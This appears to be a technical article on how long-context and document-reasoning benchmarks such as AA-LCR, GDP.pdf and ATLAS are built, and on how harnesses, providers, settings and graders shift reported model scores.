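The model must list the points exactly two steps from K7. The first step leads to M2 and R9, and the second leads to T4 and B1. A model that misses the link from K7 to R9 still finds T4 through M2 but misses B1. In a graph with thousands of links, missing one early link can make the model miss many later points. An evaluator can generate a new graph of any size, which no model can have memorised, and compute the exact answer. The drawback is that hardly anyone needs a language model for this task.

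With planted facts, repeated items and graphs, an evaluator can change the length of the input and keep everything else constant. This isn't possible with real documents, because a longer annual report also has different contents, but questions about real documents resemble ones that people ask at work.

### AA-LCR

AA-LCR has 100 questions on 30 sets of documents. In the August 2025 version, Artificial Analysis counted 234 documents and about three million tokens. The harness sends the whole set with every question, so one pass through the test uses between nine and ten million input tokens.

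The questions are spread unevenly across the seven categories of document, with 63 on company documents and only one on survey reports. The overall score therefore mostly measures how well a model works with financial reports, and scores for the small categories would mean very little.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-LCR v1.1*, the test's results page, describes the documents as ranging from 10,000 to 100,000 tokens, but this range does not fit the prompts or the individual documents very well. Complete prompts run from about 72,000 to 115,000 tokens. Individual documents average about 12,700 tokens, and the 60 government consultation papers average only about 5,400, so many documents must be shorter than 10,000. It is safer to treat AA-LCR as a test at one length, roughly 100,000 tokens, that cannot show how a model's performance changes between 10,000 and 100,000.

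More than a dozen undergraduates on short contracts wrote and checked the questions. While writing, they could test questions on three models that were already behind the frontier: GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Questions had to be hard enough for those models to fail. Artificial Analysis didn't give the writers access to frontier models, because keeping questions only because one frontier model failed them would bias the final ranking against that model.

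People then took the test with the same documents. Individual testers typically answered 40 to 60 per cent of the questions correctly on the first attempt, and every question was answered correctly by at least one tester. When shown the official answers, the testers mostly agreed with them. I expect anyone who has to read 100,000 tokens of accounts to score low, so these scores are weak evidence that the reasoning is hard. Some of the official answers were also wrong or unclear.

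Version 1.1 corrected 16 of the 100 answer keys, each worth one percentage point. It also changed the LLM judge to GPT-5.6 Luna and added a system prompt that clarifies the grading instructions. Artificial Analysis warns that scores from the two versions are not directly comparable.

In the prompt, markers show where each numbered document begins and ends, and the question follows the last document between its own markers. The harness uses text that Artificial Analysis extracted in advance, so models don't have to process PDFs. The judge gets the question, the official answer and the model's answer, but not the documents, and returns a single verdict of correct or incorrect. A model that correctly guesses $901 million therefore gets the same credit as one that finds the figure in the releases, and an answer with the right company but the wrong quarter gets none.

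Version 5.0 of the Intelligence Index dropped the test in October 2026 but kept GDP.pdf, at 5 per cent of the total.

### GDP.pdf, with two ways to read a page

Extracting text removes much of what makes real documents difficult, such as tables that run over a page break or drawings with a legend in the corner. *GDP.pdf* (Garre, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026), from Surge AI, a company that produces data and benchmarks for AI developers, aims to keep these difficulties. Professionals in ten fields, from insurance to construction, contributed 100 questions from their own work, each with the original file. The files total 4,592 pages, or about 46 per question.

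One question requires the model to list, in order, the first five companies to offer paid bereavement leave. The table covers several pages, and a footnote changes Mastercard's date, which removes the company from the first five. Another question requires the model to count the windows of the most prominent type on a building's first floor. It has to identify the type from a schedule, then find its labels on a floor plan. Good text extraction might be enough for the first question, but the second is very hard without an image of the drawing.

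Experts wrote 1,275 yes-or-no criteria for the answers, about 13 per task, and an answer must meet all of its task's criteria to pass. In one example from Artificial Analysis' *GDP.pdf Benchmark*, Gemini 3.5 Flash's answer to a question about the genetics of a connective-tissue disorder met ten of the eleven criteria but failed because it listed a related syndrome as a separate subtype of the disorder. A second measure, the average share of criteria met, gives partial credit and is far higher. In an early table from Surge AI, GPT-5.5 scored 25 per cent on the strict measure and 77 per cent on the average.

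Garre and colleagues kept a question only if at least two frontier models made a serious error on it, such as a wrong final answer or an invented fact, which is the opposite of how AA-LCR selected its questions. They used a pool of models so that no single model's weaknesses would shape the whole set. Even so, a model from that pool, unlike a newer one, faces some questions chosen partly because it failed them. They caution that the pass rates measure performance on deliberately difficult tasks, not on professional document work in general.

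The GDP.pdf team found that document length predicted difficulty poorly, and several of the hardest questions concern a single table or figure. Artificial Analysis (2026) described the benchmark as long-context document reasoning when adding it to its index, and the files are often long. But a low score may have more to do with misreading one page than with handling a long document.

The two organisations give the files to the models differently. In the original procedure, the harness attaches the raw PDF to the question and sends both to the developer's API. The API's document feature then converts the file into text, page images or both, at a resolution the evaluator doesn't control. Garre and colleagues acknowledge that this handling is part of what they measure. The conversion can also depend on the file type. According to Google's developer guide *Document understanding*, Gemini treats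 documents other than PDFs as ordinary text, so charts and formatting are lost.

Artificial Analysis does the conversion itself because these features are opaque and differ between providers. It extracts the text of every page with LiteParse, a program that includes optical character recognition for scanned pages. If the model accepts images, the harness also makes a picture of each page. The pictures come first in the message, followed by the question and then the full text. AA-LCR instead puts the question at the end.

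Page images take up a lot of room, so the harness falls back in steps when they don't fit. It starts at 150 dots per inch and can go down to 72, which leaves less than a quarter of the pixels. A line of 8-point type, a common size for footnotes, is then about 8 pixels high instead of 17. If a provider limits the number of images in a request, the harness combines two pages into one image, or up to four under a tighter limit. Beyond that, only the opening pages get images, and a note in the prompt gives the page where they stop. If the images still don't fit, the model gets the text alone. The harness never cuts or summarises the text, and a request that still cannot go through scores zero.

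In the table below, the middle column describes Surge AI's procedure and the last column Artificial Analysis's.

| | Provider converts the PDF | Evaluator converts the PDF |
|---|---|---|
| Document input | Original file | Full extracted text, with page images where supported |
| Who controls the conversion | Each provider | Evaluator, within each provider's limits |
| Attempts per task | Five | Five |
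| Tools | None | None |
| LLM judge | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.6 Luna |

The first procedure measures the model together with its provider's document service. This result is more useful to a company that plans to attach PDFs to API requests, and it favors providers with good PDF readers. But evaluators cannot tell from it whether a model read a footnote and ignored it or never received it in legible form.

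The second procedure comes closer to isolating the model, but it doesn't give every model the same input. A text-only model has to count windows on a floor plan from whatever words LiteParse found in the drawing. Two models that accept images may get them at different resolutions because their providers have different limits. If the character recognition misreads a digit, only a model with the page image has a chance of catching the error. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis extended the resizing to more cases so that images would get through to the model. Runs from before and after that change may therefore have had different inputs.

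Scores from the two procedures are therefore not comparable, even for the same model. Surge AI's *GDP.pdf* leaderboard lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 30.7 per cent, while Artificial Analysis reported 28.2 per cent in September. The gap equals about 12 of 500 attempts. It could come from the document conversion, the judge, the model's settings or chance, and the cause cannot be determined from the two scores alone. Epoch AI's *GDP.pdf* page is not an independent check, because it takes its figures from Surge AI's leaderboard.

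### When the model can search

Both GDP.pdf procedures forbid tools, so everything the model uses has to be in the prompt. With tools, the model can choose what to read. In the Equinix example, it could search the releases for "13.5%" and open one page, without having 95,000 tokens in its context window.

*GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026), a related benchmark, has 70 tasks that require answers from workbooks with 2.18 million filled cells in total, an average of about 31,000 per task. An analyst would filter and sum such a file with software, so the benchmark gives the agent spreadsheet tools in a container to do the same.

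τ³-Banking, a simulated customer-service test, has about 700 policy documents with a total of some 195,000 tokens. They would fit in a million-token window, but in the configuration that Artificial Analysis uses, the model has to find the relevant policies with two text-search tools. One ranks documents by how well their words match a query, and the other finds exact strings. If the model gives a customer the wrong answer, it may have misread the policy, or it may have searched for "refund" when the document used "reversal" and never found the policy at all. With all 700 documents in the prompt, the second explanation would no longer apply, but the model would have to pick out the right policy from 195,000 tokens by itself.

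## What long-context tests find and how their design changes the scores

At around 100,000 tokens, the best models now answer most questions about ordinary business documents correctly. In mid-November 2026, Artificial Analysis listed Kimi K3 (Max), from the Chinese company Moonshot, first on AA-LCR v1.1 at 88.7 per cent. Step 5 Preview scored 88.3 per cent and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 86.3 per cent.

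The order of those three means little. The test has 100 questions, so less than half a question separates first place from second. If the questions are a random sample of what an analyst might ask, a score of 88.7 per cent has a standard error of about 3.2 points, and rerunning the same questions doesn't remove that uncertainty. By late November, Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* labelled the test "Legacy".

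Scores on GDP.pdf are far lower. At about the same time, Artificial Analysis ranked Gemini 4 Neon (High) first at 33.4 per cent, followed by Gemini 4 Neon (Medium) and Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Medium), both at 32.8 per cent. Each model makes 500 attempts, so the leader passed 167 and the other two passed 164 each.

GDP.pdf's scoring rule and choice of questions both lower its scores, so it would be a mistake to attribute the drop from 88.7 to 33.4 to longer documents. An answer has to meet about 13 criteria, and a model that met each one independently 92 per cent of the time would pass only about a third of its attempts. Frontier models had also already failed the questions chosen for the test. On GDP.xlsx, where agents have spreadsheet tools, Garre and colleagues report 38.3 per cent for the best model, Gemini 4 Argon, and a median of 19.3 per cent across 20 model configurations. The tasks are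 different, so the five-point gap between the leaders on the two tests doesn't show whether tools help.

### Scores from 8,000 to a million tokens

Few evaluators test models much beyond 100,000 tokens, partly because of the cost. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models at eight lengths, doubling from 8,000 tokens to a million. The full procedure uses about 1.7 billion tokens per model, about 45 per cent of them in the million-token prompts. The team is from Fudan University and Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, but none of the 26 models is Meituan's.

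ATLAS has three parts. The foundational part covers retrieval of repeated items, aggregation of scattered facts and reasoning over graphs. The application part covers questions on retrieved passages, learning from examples in the prompt, code, and memory of long conversations. The last part consists of AA-LCR and LongBench v2, another set of questions on long documents, both at their original lengths. For each ability in the other two parts, the score is the area under the curve of score against length, divided by the width of the range:

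AUC = Σ (ℓᵢ₊₁ − ℓᵢ) × [*s*(ℓᵢ) + *s*(ℓᵢ₊₁)] / 2 ÷ (ℓₙ − ℓ₀)

Here *s*(ℓ) is the score at length ℓ. Because each length is double the previous one, the interval from 512,000 to a million tokens carries half the weight in the widest range. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three parts, so one weak part lowers it sharply. A model's "8K–1M" score is an average over the whole range, and its score at a million tokens is usually lower.

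| Model | Foundational: to 128K → to 1M | Application: to 128K → to 1M | Overall: to 128K → to 1M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.4 → 66.3 | 75.0 → 66.4 | 77.8 → 68.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 → 77.2 | 72.9 → 64.0 | 77.1 → 70.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.4 → 78.6 | 65.7 → 56.3 | 74.6 → 67.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.0 → 58.7 | 64.3 → 48.2 | 73.7 → 58.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.1 → 46.4 | 69.5 → 45.0 | 69.9 → 51.8 |

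Gemini 3.1 Pro leads by 0.7 points up to 128,000 tokens, but each score has a margin of error of about 1.5 points, so this is effectively a tie. Claude Opus 4.6 leads by two points up to a million tokens, which is only just outside what chance could produce. The change is much clearer on the foundational tasks, where Opus's lead grows from 2.6 points over the shorter range to 10.9 over the longer one. Gemini leads on the application tasks over both ranges.

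When the range of prompt lengths extends to a million tokens, 20 of the 26 models change rank, but only seven move by two places or more. Most of the changes are in the middle of the table. GPT-5.2 is an exception, falling from fourth to eighth. A ranking from the 128,000-token prompts alone has a correlation of 0.977 with the full ranking.

Some of the larger drops in score occurred because the harness cut text from the middle of prompts that exceeded a model's context window. Claude Opus 4.5 has a 200,000-token window, and its score fell from 66.4 at 128,000 tokens to 54.4 at 256,000, where part of the prompt was missing. Truncation may also have lowered GPT-5.2's scores, since *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) gives an input limit of 272,000 tokens for its predecessor, GPT-5. Scoring models on truncated prompts is fair to a buyer who needs to submit a million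 tokens, but it shows little about how well a model reads the text it receives. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) uses a design meant to separate the effect of truncation from reading ability, comparing the same model on the same question at different levels of truncation.

The table also shows that newer models have improved more at longer context lengths. GPT-5.5 beats GPT-5.2 by 0.9 points up to 128,000 tokens and by 9.6 points up to a million. Opus 4.6 beats Opus 4.5 by 7.2 and 18.7 points over the same ranges. Larger context windows probably account for a good part of those gains. ATLAS dates from May 2026, before the Gemini 4 and GPT-6 models, so the current leaders' scores may well decline less as context grows.

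### Advertised length and reliable length

A developer can advertise a context window of a million tokens if the model accepts that much text and returns an answer, even if the answer is wrong. The *reliable length* is the longest input at which a model's score on a stated task stays above a stated threshold.

To measure it, an evaluator takes one set of questions and builds prompts of several lengths around each, counting tokens with one tokenizer. The evidence has to be complete at every length, and its position should vary in the same way at each. The evaluator also chooses the threshold before seeing the scores. If *s*(ℓ₀) is the score at the shortest length and τ is the share of it that the model must keep, then

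reliable length = the largest tested ℓ for which *s*(ℓ′) ≥ τ × *s*(ℓ₀) at every tested ℓ′ ≤ ℓ.

Take two hypothetical models, both advertised at a million tokens, with 100 questions at each length and τ = 0.85.

| Score (%) at | 8K | 32K | 128K | 256K | 512K | 1M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 94 | 92 | 88 | 79 | 66 | 51 |
| Model B | 80 | 80 | 78 | 75 | 70 | 62 |

Model A has to score at least 79.9, which gives it a reliable length of 128,000 tokens. Model B has to score only 68, which gives it 512,000. Model A scores higher at every length up to 256,000 tokens, but model B has the longer reliable length partly because it starts from a lower score. With an absolute threshold of 85 per cent, model A would keep its 128,000 tokens and model B would have no reliable length. Evaluators should therefore report the scores along with the reliable length. Sampling error also matters,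 because model A misses its threshold of 79.9 at 256,000 tokens by less than one question, and the standard error there is about four points.

Published results often cover too few lengths for this calculation. In *CorpusQA* (2026), whose questions require analysis of a whole collection of documents, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 80.2 at 128,000 tokens and 50.7 at a million. With 128,000 tokens as the starting point and τ = 0.85, the threshold is 68.2, so the model's reliable length is somewhere between 128,000 and a million tokens. That range is too wide to help anyone choose a prompt size. Gemini 2.5 Pro still did far better at a million tokens than the other models, including MiniMax-M1-80k, which scored 11.6.

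Many models' scores fall well before 128,000 tokens. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens and found a median drop of 10.4 percentage points. Llama 3.1 405B lost 26.5 points and fell from 12th place to 17th, behind several much smaller models. One model lost nothing. Much of the decline came from models making up answers. GLM 4.5 Air, for example, made up answers about things absent from the documents 3.4 per cent of the time at 32,000 tokens and 12.4 per cent at 128,000. Each result uses the model's best temperature and hardware at that length, so a user with fixed settings might see a different drop.

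The length a model can handle reliably also depends heavily on the task. Zhang and colleagues point out that frontier models can find a single planted fact in more than a million tokens but struggle at far shorter lengths when the answer depends on almost every line. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) varies the difficulty of synthetic tasks while keeping every prompt at 128,000 tokens. Several frontier models did well on the easier versions, but every model's score collapsed as the tasks got harder.

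*Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) tested models on chains of logical deduction. GPT-5.5 stayed accurate up to 16 steps and declined at 20 to 22, while Claude Opus 4.7 fell sharply between 14 and 16. According to the paper, all the prompts were well inside the advertised context windows. But longer chains also came with longer prompts, so the results can't show how much of the decline is due to prompt length.

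### Length, position and competing text

Chroma tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, and found that they became less reliable as the input grew, even on simple tasks, an effect usually called "context rot". In most tests, though, a longer prompt also contains more text that resembles the evidence and more places where the evidence might be. To show which of these three factors matters, an experiment has to vary one and hold the other two constant.

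*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) used a deliberately simple task. One sentence in the prompt gives "the secret code of the river" as a four-digit number, and the model has to supply that number at the end. Liu kept the total length and the sentence's position fixed and changed only the surrounding text. One condition used neutral filler, such as random numbers or one repeated sentence. The other used more sentences of the same form, giving secret codes for other nouns and sometimes a different code for the river.

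Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, scored 96 to 100 per cent with up to 32,000 tokens of neutral filler. When competing sentences replaced the filler, the model scored 11 to 21 per cent at 8,000 tokens and above.

Liu's explanation comes from attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs earlier tokens when it produces the next one. The share of attention that goes to the evidence is

*a*\* = *e*^(*s*\*) / (*e*^(*s*\*) + Σ *e*^(*s*ⱼ)),

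where *s*\* is the evidence's attention score and the *s*ⱼ are the scores of everything else. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the exponential is 1,000 for the evidence and 0.01 for each of 30,000 neutral tokens. The evidence then gets 1,000/1,300, or 77 per cent, of the attention. Two near-copies at 900 each would cut its share to 32 per cent. In Liu's measurements on Qwen2.5-1.5B, performance held up until the share fell to about 35 per cent and then dropped steeply. Across five models, the attention share explained between 35 and 58 per cent of the variation in loss, and length explained at most 8 per cent.

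The result is weaker evidence than it looks about the effect of similar but irrelevant text. Nearly all the drop in accuracy came from sentences that gave the river a different code, and prompts of 32,000 tokens contained about 50 of these on average. Nothing in the prompt identifies the right code, so a careful human reader couldn't answer either. Some prompts of up to about 2,000 tokens had no such contradiction, and accuracy on those was 97 to 100 per cent. Sentences that shared only the format made very little difference, but Liu couldn't test them alone in longer prompts because every prompt of 4,096 tokens or more contained at least one contradiction.

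The experiment is more convincing on length itself. Du and colleagues had earlier hidden the added tokens from the model's attention and kept the evidence at its original distance from the question. Scores still fell, which suggested that length alone lowers them. Liu reproduced the drop on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, where hiding 30,000 tokens lowered two models' scores by between 11 and 18 points. On the secret-code task, hiding 32,000 tokens of filler lowered the score by 46 points, but leaving the same filler visible did not lower it at all. Hiding text leaves a long gap in the position numbering that models don't encounter in training, and that gap may cause the drop.

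Input length can still affect reasoning. On MMLU, adding about 4,000 tokens of blank space lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's score from 59.1 per cent to 36.0, while neutral text of the same length lowered it only to 57.5. Liu's retrieval experiments also used models with at most 3 billion parameters, far fewer than any frontier model has.

In *Lost in the Middle* (2024), the standard reference on position, Nelson Liu and colleagues found that models use evidence less well in the middle of a long input than near its ends. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) describes a test that crosses four input lengths, ten positions, four levels of distractor similarity and four types of reasoning, with five random versions of each combination, for a total of 3,200 prompts. Five prompts are too few to judge any one combination, but an evaluator can compare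 positions by pooling the hundreds of prompts at each one. The longest prompts have 32,000 tokens, which is short by current standards.

A question's wording can affect scores because a model can sometimes find the evidence by matching words. In the example of the boathouse key under the blue tile, most of the question's words appear in the evidence. The question "How could a visitor get into the rowing club's shed?" would share almost no words with that evidence, so the model would have to connect the two by meaning. NoLiMa, a 2025 benchmark, removed this overlap, and according to Liu's summary, scores then fell faster as the input grew. Newer models that do well on the plain planted-fact test may not do as well on questions that share no words with the evidence.

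### Reading with code and search

All these tests put the text in the prompt. Zhang and colleagues compared several ways of letting a model read selected parts of it instead. The simplest used two coding agents, OpenCode and Claude Code, with the text either in the initial prompt or in a file they could open and search. The table gives the score for the prompt first, then for the file.

| Agent and model | CodeQA (23K–4.2M tokens) | BrowseComp-Plus (6M–11M) | OOLONG (131K) |
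|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, GPT-5 | 18 → 64 | 0 → 94 | 32 → 52 |
| OpenCode, Qwen3-Coder | 12 → 40 | 0 → 58 | 36 → 24 |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.1 | 12 → 62 | 0 → 84 | 40 → 48 |

CodeQA has questions about code repositories, and BrowseComp-Plus has questions whose answers require several documents out of a thousand. The large gains on both come largely from prompts that didn't fit in the context window, so putting them in a file was the only workable option. OOLONG gives a fairer comparison because its 131,000 tokens fit in the window. Its questions require the model to classify nearly every entry in a long list and then count or compare the classes. With the text in a file, two of the three agents improved, and the third, which used Qwen3-Coder, got worse.

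Zhang and colleagues propose a *recursive language model*, in which the harness loads the text into a Python session as a variable. The model's first input contains only basic facts about the text, such as its length and a short opening extract. The model then writes code to inspect and divide the text, and that code can call a language model on each piece. For an OOLONG question, the code might send the entries to a language model in batches for labelling, then store and count the labels, so that no single call needs the whole list.

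With GPT-5, this raised the OOLONG score from 44 for a single direct call to 56. On OOLONG-Pairs, a harder variant that requires comparing entries, the score rose from 0.1 to 58, although those prompts had only 32,000 tokens. Without the extra model calls, the OOLONG score was 36, lower than for a single direct call. In such runs, the code often had to rely on keywords, which are a poor substitute for reading each entry.

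Retrieval has the same weakness. In another of their tests, GPT-5 used a search tool that ranks passages by matching words. It scored 51 on BrowseComp-Plus, where a few documents contain the answer, but 38 on OOLONG, where a search cannot narrow down what to read.

*You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) argues that most work doesn't need large context windows. Its agents compact their context often, commonly keeping it between 16,000 and 50,000 tokens, and use a command line to read documents stored outside it. The tests include AA-LCR and RULER at up to 500,000 tokens, and the main models are Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The paper reports little or no loss of accuracy. It also reports that generating a token after 256,000 tokens of context costs 3.6 to 7 times as much as after 16,000, depending on the model, so even a small loss might be worth accepting.

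### Whether such a score measures the window, the harness or both

If an agent never has more than 50,000 tokens in its context while answering an AA-LCR question, its score is nearly useless as a measure of the context window, because even a high score doesn't show that the agent can read all of the roughly 100,000 tokens at once.

There is still a good case for crediting the model, since it chooses the search terms, writes the code, and decides when it has read enough. People search long files too, and a company with ten thousand contracts cares whether the answer is right. If every model gets the same tools and instructions, the comparison is as fair as any other common-harness test.

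But the harness clearly affects scores a great deal. In the OpenCode comparison, GPT-5's CodeQA score rose from 18 to 64 when the only change was where the harness put the text. Instructions may matter almost as much. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) reproduces a prompt for the coding agent Pi. The prompt warns the model that reading the whole file will overflow its context and score zero, and tells it to check the file's size, search by keyword, read small ranges and do any counting with shell commands. A model without this warning might open the whole file and fail, and a leaderboard would record this as a wrong answer. The recursive GPT-5 runs also used a second model, GPT-5-mini, for the calls on individual pieces.

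The score therefore measures how well a model and harness together answer questions from a large body of text. An evaluator who wants to test the context window itself has to put all the text in a single prompt. Running the same questions both ways would show how much the delivery method adds to the score. A single prompt is not possible when the text is longer than the largest context windows. *CorpusQA* goes up to 10 million tokens, and its results at 4 million and above come entirely from retrieval systems and agents with a separate memory.

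There is only weak evidence that the delivery method changes the order of models. When the models read the text directly, GPT-5 beat Qwen3-Coder on CodeQA (24 to 20) and OOLONG (44 to 36). When both could use code but make no further model calls, Qwen3-Coder led on CodeQA (66 to 58) and OOLONG (43.5 to 36). With one level of model calls, GPT-5 led again on both. OOLONG has only 50 tasks, and the CodeQA scores are all even numbers, which suggests that it also has about 50 questions. An eight-point lead would then be about four questions, which could easily be due to chance. On BrowseComp-Plus, which has 150 questions, GPT-5 stayed well ahead under every method that produced usable scores.

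If the reversals are real, they may be due more to the models' programming than to their reading. Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen3-Coder made many more syntax errors than GPT-5 in these runs, and each further level of calls added another point at which such errors could make the answer wrong.

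## Model access, settings and grading

A common harness fixes H in score(M, H, s, g) but not the other three terms. The evaluator still has to access the model through a host's servers, choose its settings and grade its output. Two evaluators who do these things differently can get different scores for the same model in the same harness.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit research group, tried to reproduce OpenAI's scores on SWE-bench Pro with OpenAI's own harness, Codex. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* gives 54.7 per cent for GPT-5.4 on the 731 tasks, where OpenAI had reported 57.7. GPT-5.4 mini scored 3.7 points below its reported score, and GPT-5.4 nano only 0.3 points below. CAIS gave each task eight processors, 16 GB of memory and 100 minutes, and restricted agents' access to existing fixes. Any of those conditions could explain GPT-5.4's three-point shortfall,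 which is about 22 tasks. Chance could also explain it, because repeating a run of this size can move the score by a point or two.

### Prompts, temperature and output limits

Prompts and settings differ even for GPQA-Diamond, a simple test to run. It has 198 multiple-choice science questions with four options each, so an evaluator needs only a prompt and a way to extract the chosen letter. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs benchmarks on many developers' models, looked at four public packages for this test and found that each worded the prompt differently. Only two of the prompts include an instruction to think step by step. The packages' default temperatures are 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.

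*Temperature* controls how random the choice of each token is. The model gives every possible next token a score *z*, and the software turns the scores into probabilities proportional to *e*^(*z*/*T*), where *T* is the temperature. If one token scores a point higher than another, it is 2.7 times as likely at *T* = 1 and 7.4 times as likely at *T* = 0.5. At *T* = 0, the software always picks the token with the highest score. Artificial Analysis uses 0 for models that answer without reasoning first and 0.6 for reasoning models, unless the developer recommends something else. The models it compares therefore often run at different temperatures.

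Epoch AI tried several prompts and temperatures with gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, at high reasoning effort. Average scores ranged from 74 to 80 per cent. The difference of about 12 questions was not statistically significant, and repeated runs of a single implementation varied just as much. The result covers one model on one short-question test. Epoch AI says prompts mattered more for older models and still matter a great deal in agent tasks, where the prompt also has to explain the tools.

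Output limits can lower a reasoning model's score, because the model may produce tens of thousands of tokens before it answers, and if the limit cuts it off, there is no answer to grade. Epoch AI found that gpt-oss 120B needs more than 32,000 tokens to do GPQA-Diamond properly, which is more than some providers allow. Artificial Analysis limits models without reasoning to 16,384 output tokens but gives each reasoning model the maximum its developer discloses. An equal cap would mostly penalise the models that reason longest, even though it would look fairer.

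### Who serves the model

Any company with enough hardware can serve an open-weight model, and dozens do. Epoch AI ran GPQA-Diamond on several open models from late 2025, including gpt-oss 120B, GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking, changing only the provider. It averaged four runs for each pairing of model and provider. Every model's score varied by provider, but some models' scores varied much more than others.

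Most of the causes were mundane. Some providers rejected requests because they were receiving too many. Others returned empty or cut-off answers well before the token limit, or applied a lower limit than they advertised. When requests for gpt-oss went to Amazon Bedrock through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers, the reasoning-effort setting did not arrive correctly, and the model performed the same at all three effort levels. An evaluator who used only that route could easily have concluded that longer reasoning does not improve gpt-oss's performance.

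Part of the spread reflects provider reliability, because Epoch AI retried a failed call up to three times and counted it as wrong if it still failed. Suppose a model answers 80 per cent of questions correctly when its calls succeed, but one call in ten fails even after the retries. It scores 72 per cent under that rule and 80 per cent if the evaluator excludes the failures. Epoch AI used the rule only to compare providers, and on its own benchmark pages it normally clears the errors before reporting a score. Artificial Analysis retries up to 30 times, reviews the remaining failures by hand, and withholds results that persistent failures have distorted.

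Providers also did noticeably worse with GLM-4.6, which was new, than with the established Qwen3. This is a problem for independent evaluators, who want to publish as soon as a model is released, when bugs are most common.

*Token Arena* (2026) compared 19 services offering gpt-oss-120B. Accuracy on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, ranged from 41.5 to 51.0 per cent in the table's rows, although the caption gives a wider gap of 12.5 points and attributes it to versions served at reduced numerical precision. Speed varied twelvefold, from 248 to 2,988 tokens per second, and for agents this difference could matter more than the difference in accuracy. A run that needs 600,000 output tokens would take about 40 minutes to generate them on the slowest service and a little over three on the fastest. Under a half-hour limit, the run would time out on the slowest service but have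 most of its time left on the fastest.

Two providers with identical hardware can still use different software to run the same model. *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect* (2026) tested three models on six benchmarks, using five software packages for running models. Scores changed significantly between packages even when the software always chose the top-scoring token, which removes sampling randomness. One possible reason is rounding, because a tiny numerical difference can change which token scores highest, and all later tokens depend on that one. With each package left at its default settings, roughly 39 per cent of the variability came from the package. The rest came from sampling and differences between default settings, both of which evaluators can avoid by matching and disclosing their settings.

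*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) argues that evaluations test a service rather than just a model. It defines a service by its model version, provider, interface, context limits, price, speed, reliability and time of measurement. Time is included because a provider can change most of the other attributes without changing the model's name.

Moonshot has started publishing reference results for its Kimi models so that others can check a provider. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reports a score of 98.4 per cent on AIME 2025, averaged over 32 runs at temperature 1.0 with up to 98,304 output tokens. A provider that scores well below this at the same settings probably has a fault. The developer's own service is the natural reference for any open model, but Epoch AI notes that it often gives weaker guarantees about data security, so evaluators may not want to send it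 private questions.

### What the interface leaves out

The harness calls the model through an API, which determines what the harness can send back at the next step. MiniMax (2025), a Chinese developer, tested its M2 model with and without the reasoning from earlier steps. M2 reasons, calls a tool, reads the result and reasons again. OpenAI's Chat Completions API, which many other providers copy, does not let a harness return the earlier reasoning, so the harness sends back the model's actions and their results without the plan behind them.

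| Benchmark | Earlier reasoning kept | Earlier reasoning dropped |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 87 | 64 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 44.0 | 31.4 |
| GAIA (general assistant tasks) | 75.7 | 67.9 |
| xBench | 72.0 | 66.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (bug repair) | 69.4 | 67.2 |

The 23-point gap on τ²-bench is larger than most gaps between neighbouring models on a leaderboard. MiniMax reported these figures for its own model, without error margins, in a post that recommends its API. It does not explain why bug-repair scores fell so little. Perhaps the code itself preserves much of the agent's progress, whereas in a customer-service conversation the plan may not be recorded anywhere else.

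An evaluator can use the same code for every model by sending all requests through Chat Completions, but a model trained to reread its own reasoning will then lose access to it, while models that never did so are unaffected. OpenAI, which has its own interest in the question, reports gains of up to 3 per cent on SWE-bench Verified from its newer Responses API, according to Epoch AI. Using each developer's preferred API while keeping the prompts, tools and limits the same seems the better compromise, although the evaluator then has to maintain several connections, which leaves more room for bugs.

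### Reasoning effort

Many models have a setting for how much they think, and changing it can affect a score as much as switching models. In Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench Hard*, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.9 per cent at its Max setting and 62.9 per cent at Medium. GPT-5.6 Terra, a weaker model in the same family, scored 62.9 per cent at Xhigh. So Sol leads Terra by three points or ties with it, depending on Sol's setting, which many charts leave out.

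The effect is not always that large. On Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, which lists each level in its own row, Claude Fable 5.1 scores 91.4 per cent on Max and 91.0 per cent on Xhigh. The labels have no common unit, so one developer's "high" may use several times as many tokens as another's. An evaluator can match models by label, tokens or cost, and the three methods may give different rankings.

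Evaluators may not control the reasoning effort when they run a model in its native harness. Epoch AI warns on its Terminal-Bench page that some of these harnesses fix the effort or adjust it during a run, and that an outside evaluator cannot correct this or find out what level was used.

### Verifiers and their repair

A verifier can grade a finished run easily, without anyone having to judge style or intent, but its tests can be wrong. Terminal-Bench (2026) repaired 28 of its 89 tasks for version 2.1. Nine relied on something outside the benchmark, such as a software package on the internet, that had since changed. Others allowed too little time or memory for a valid approach. In a third group, the instructions didn't match the tests. One task asked for a query in PostgreSQL, a database system, but its tests checked for the output of a different one, Spark SQL, so an agent could fail by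 following the instructions.

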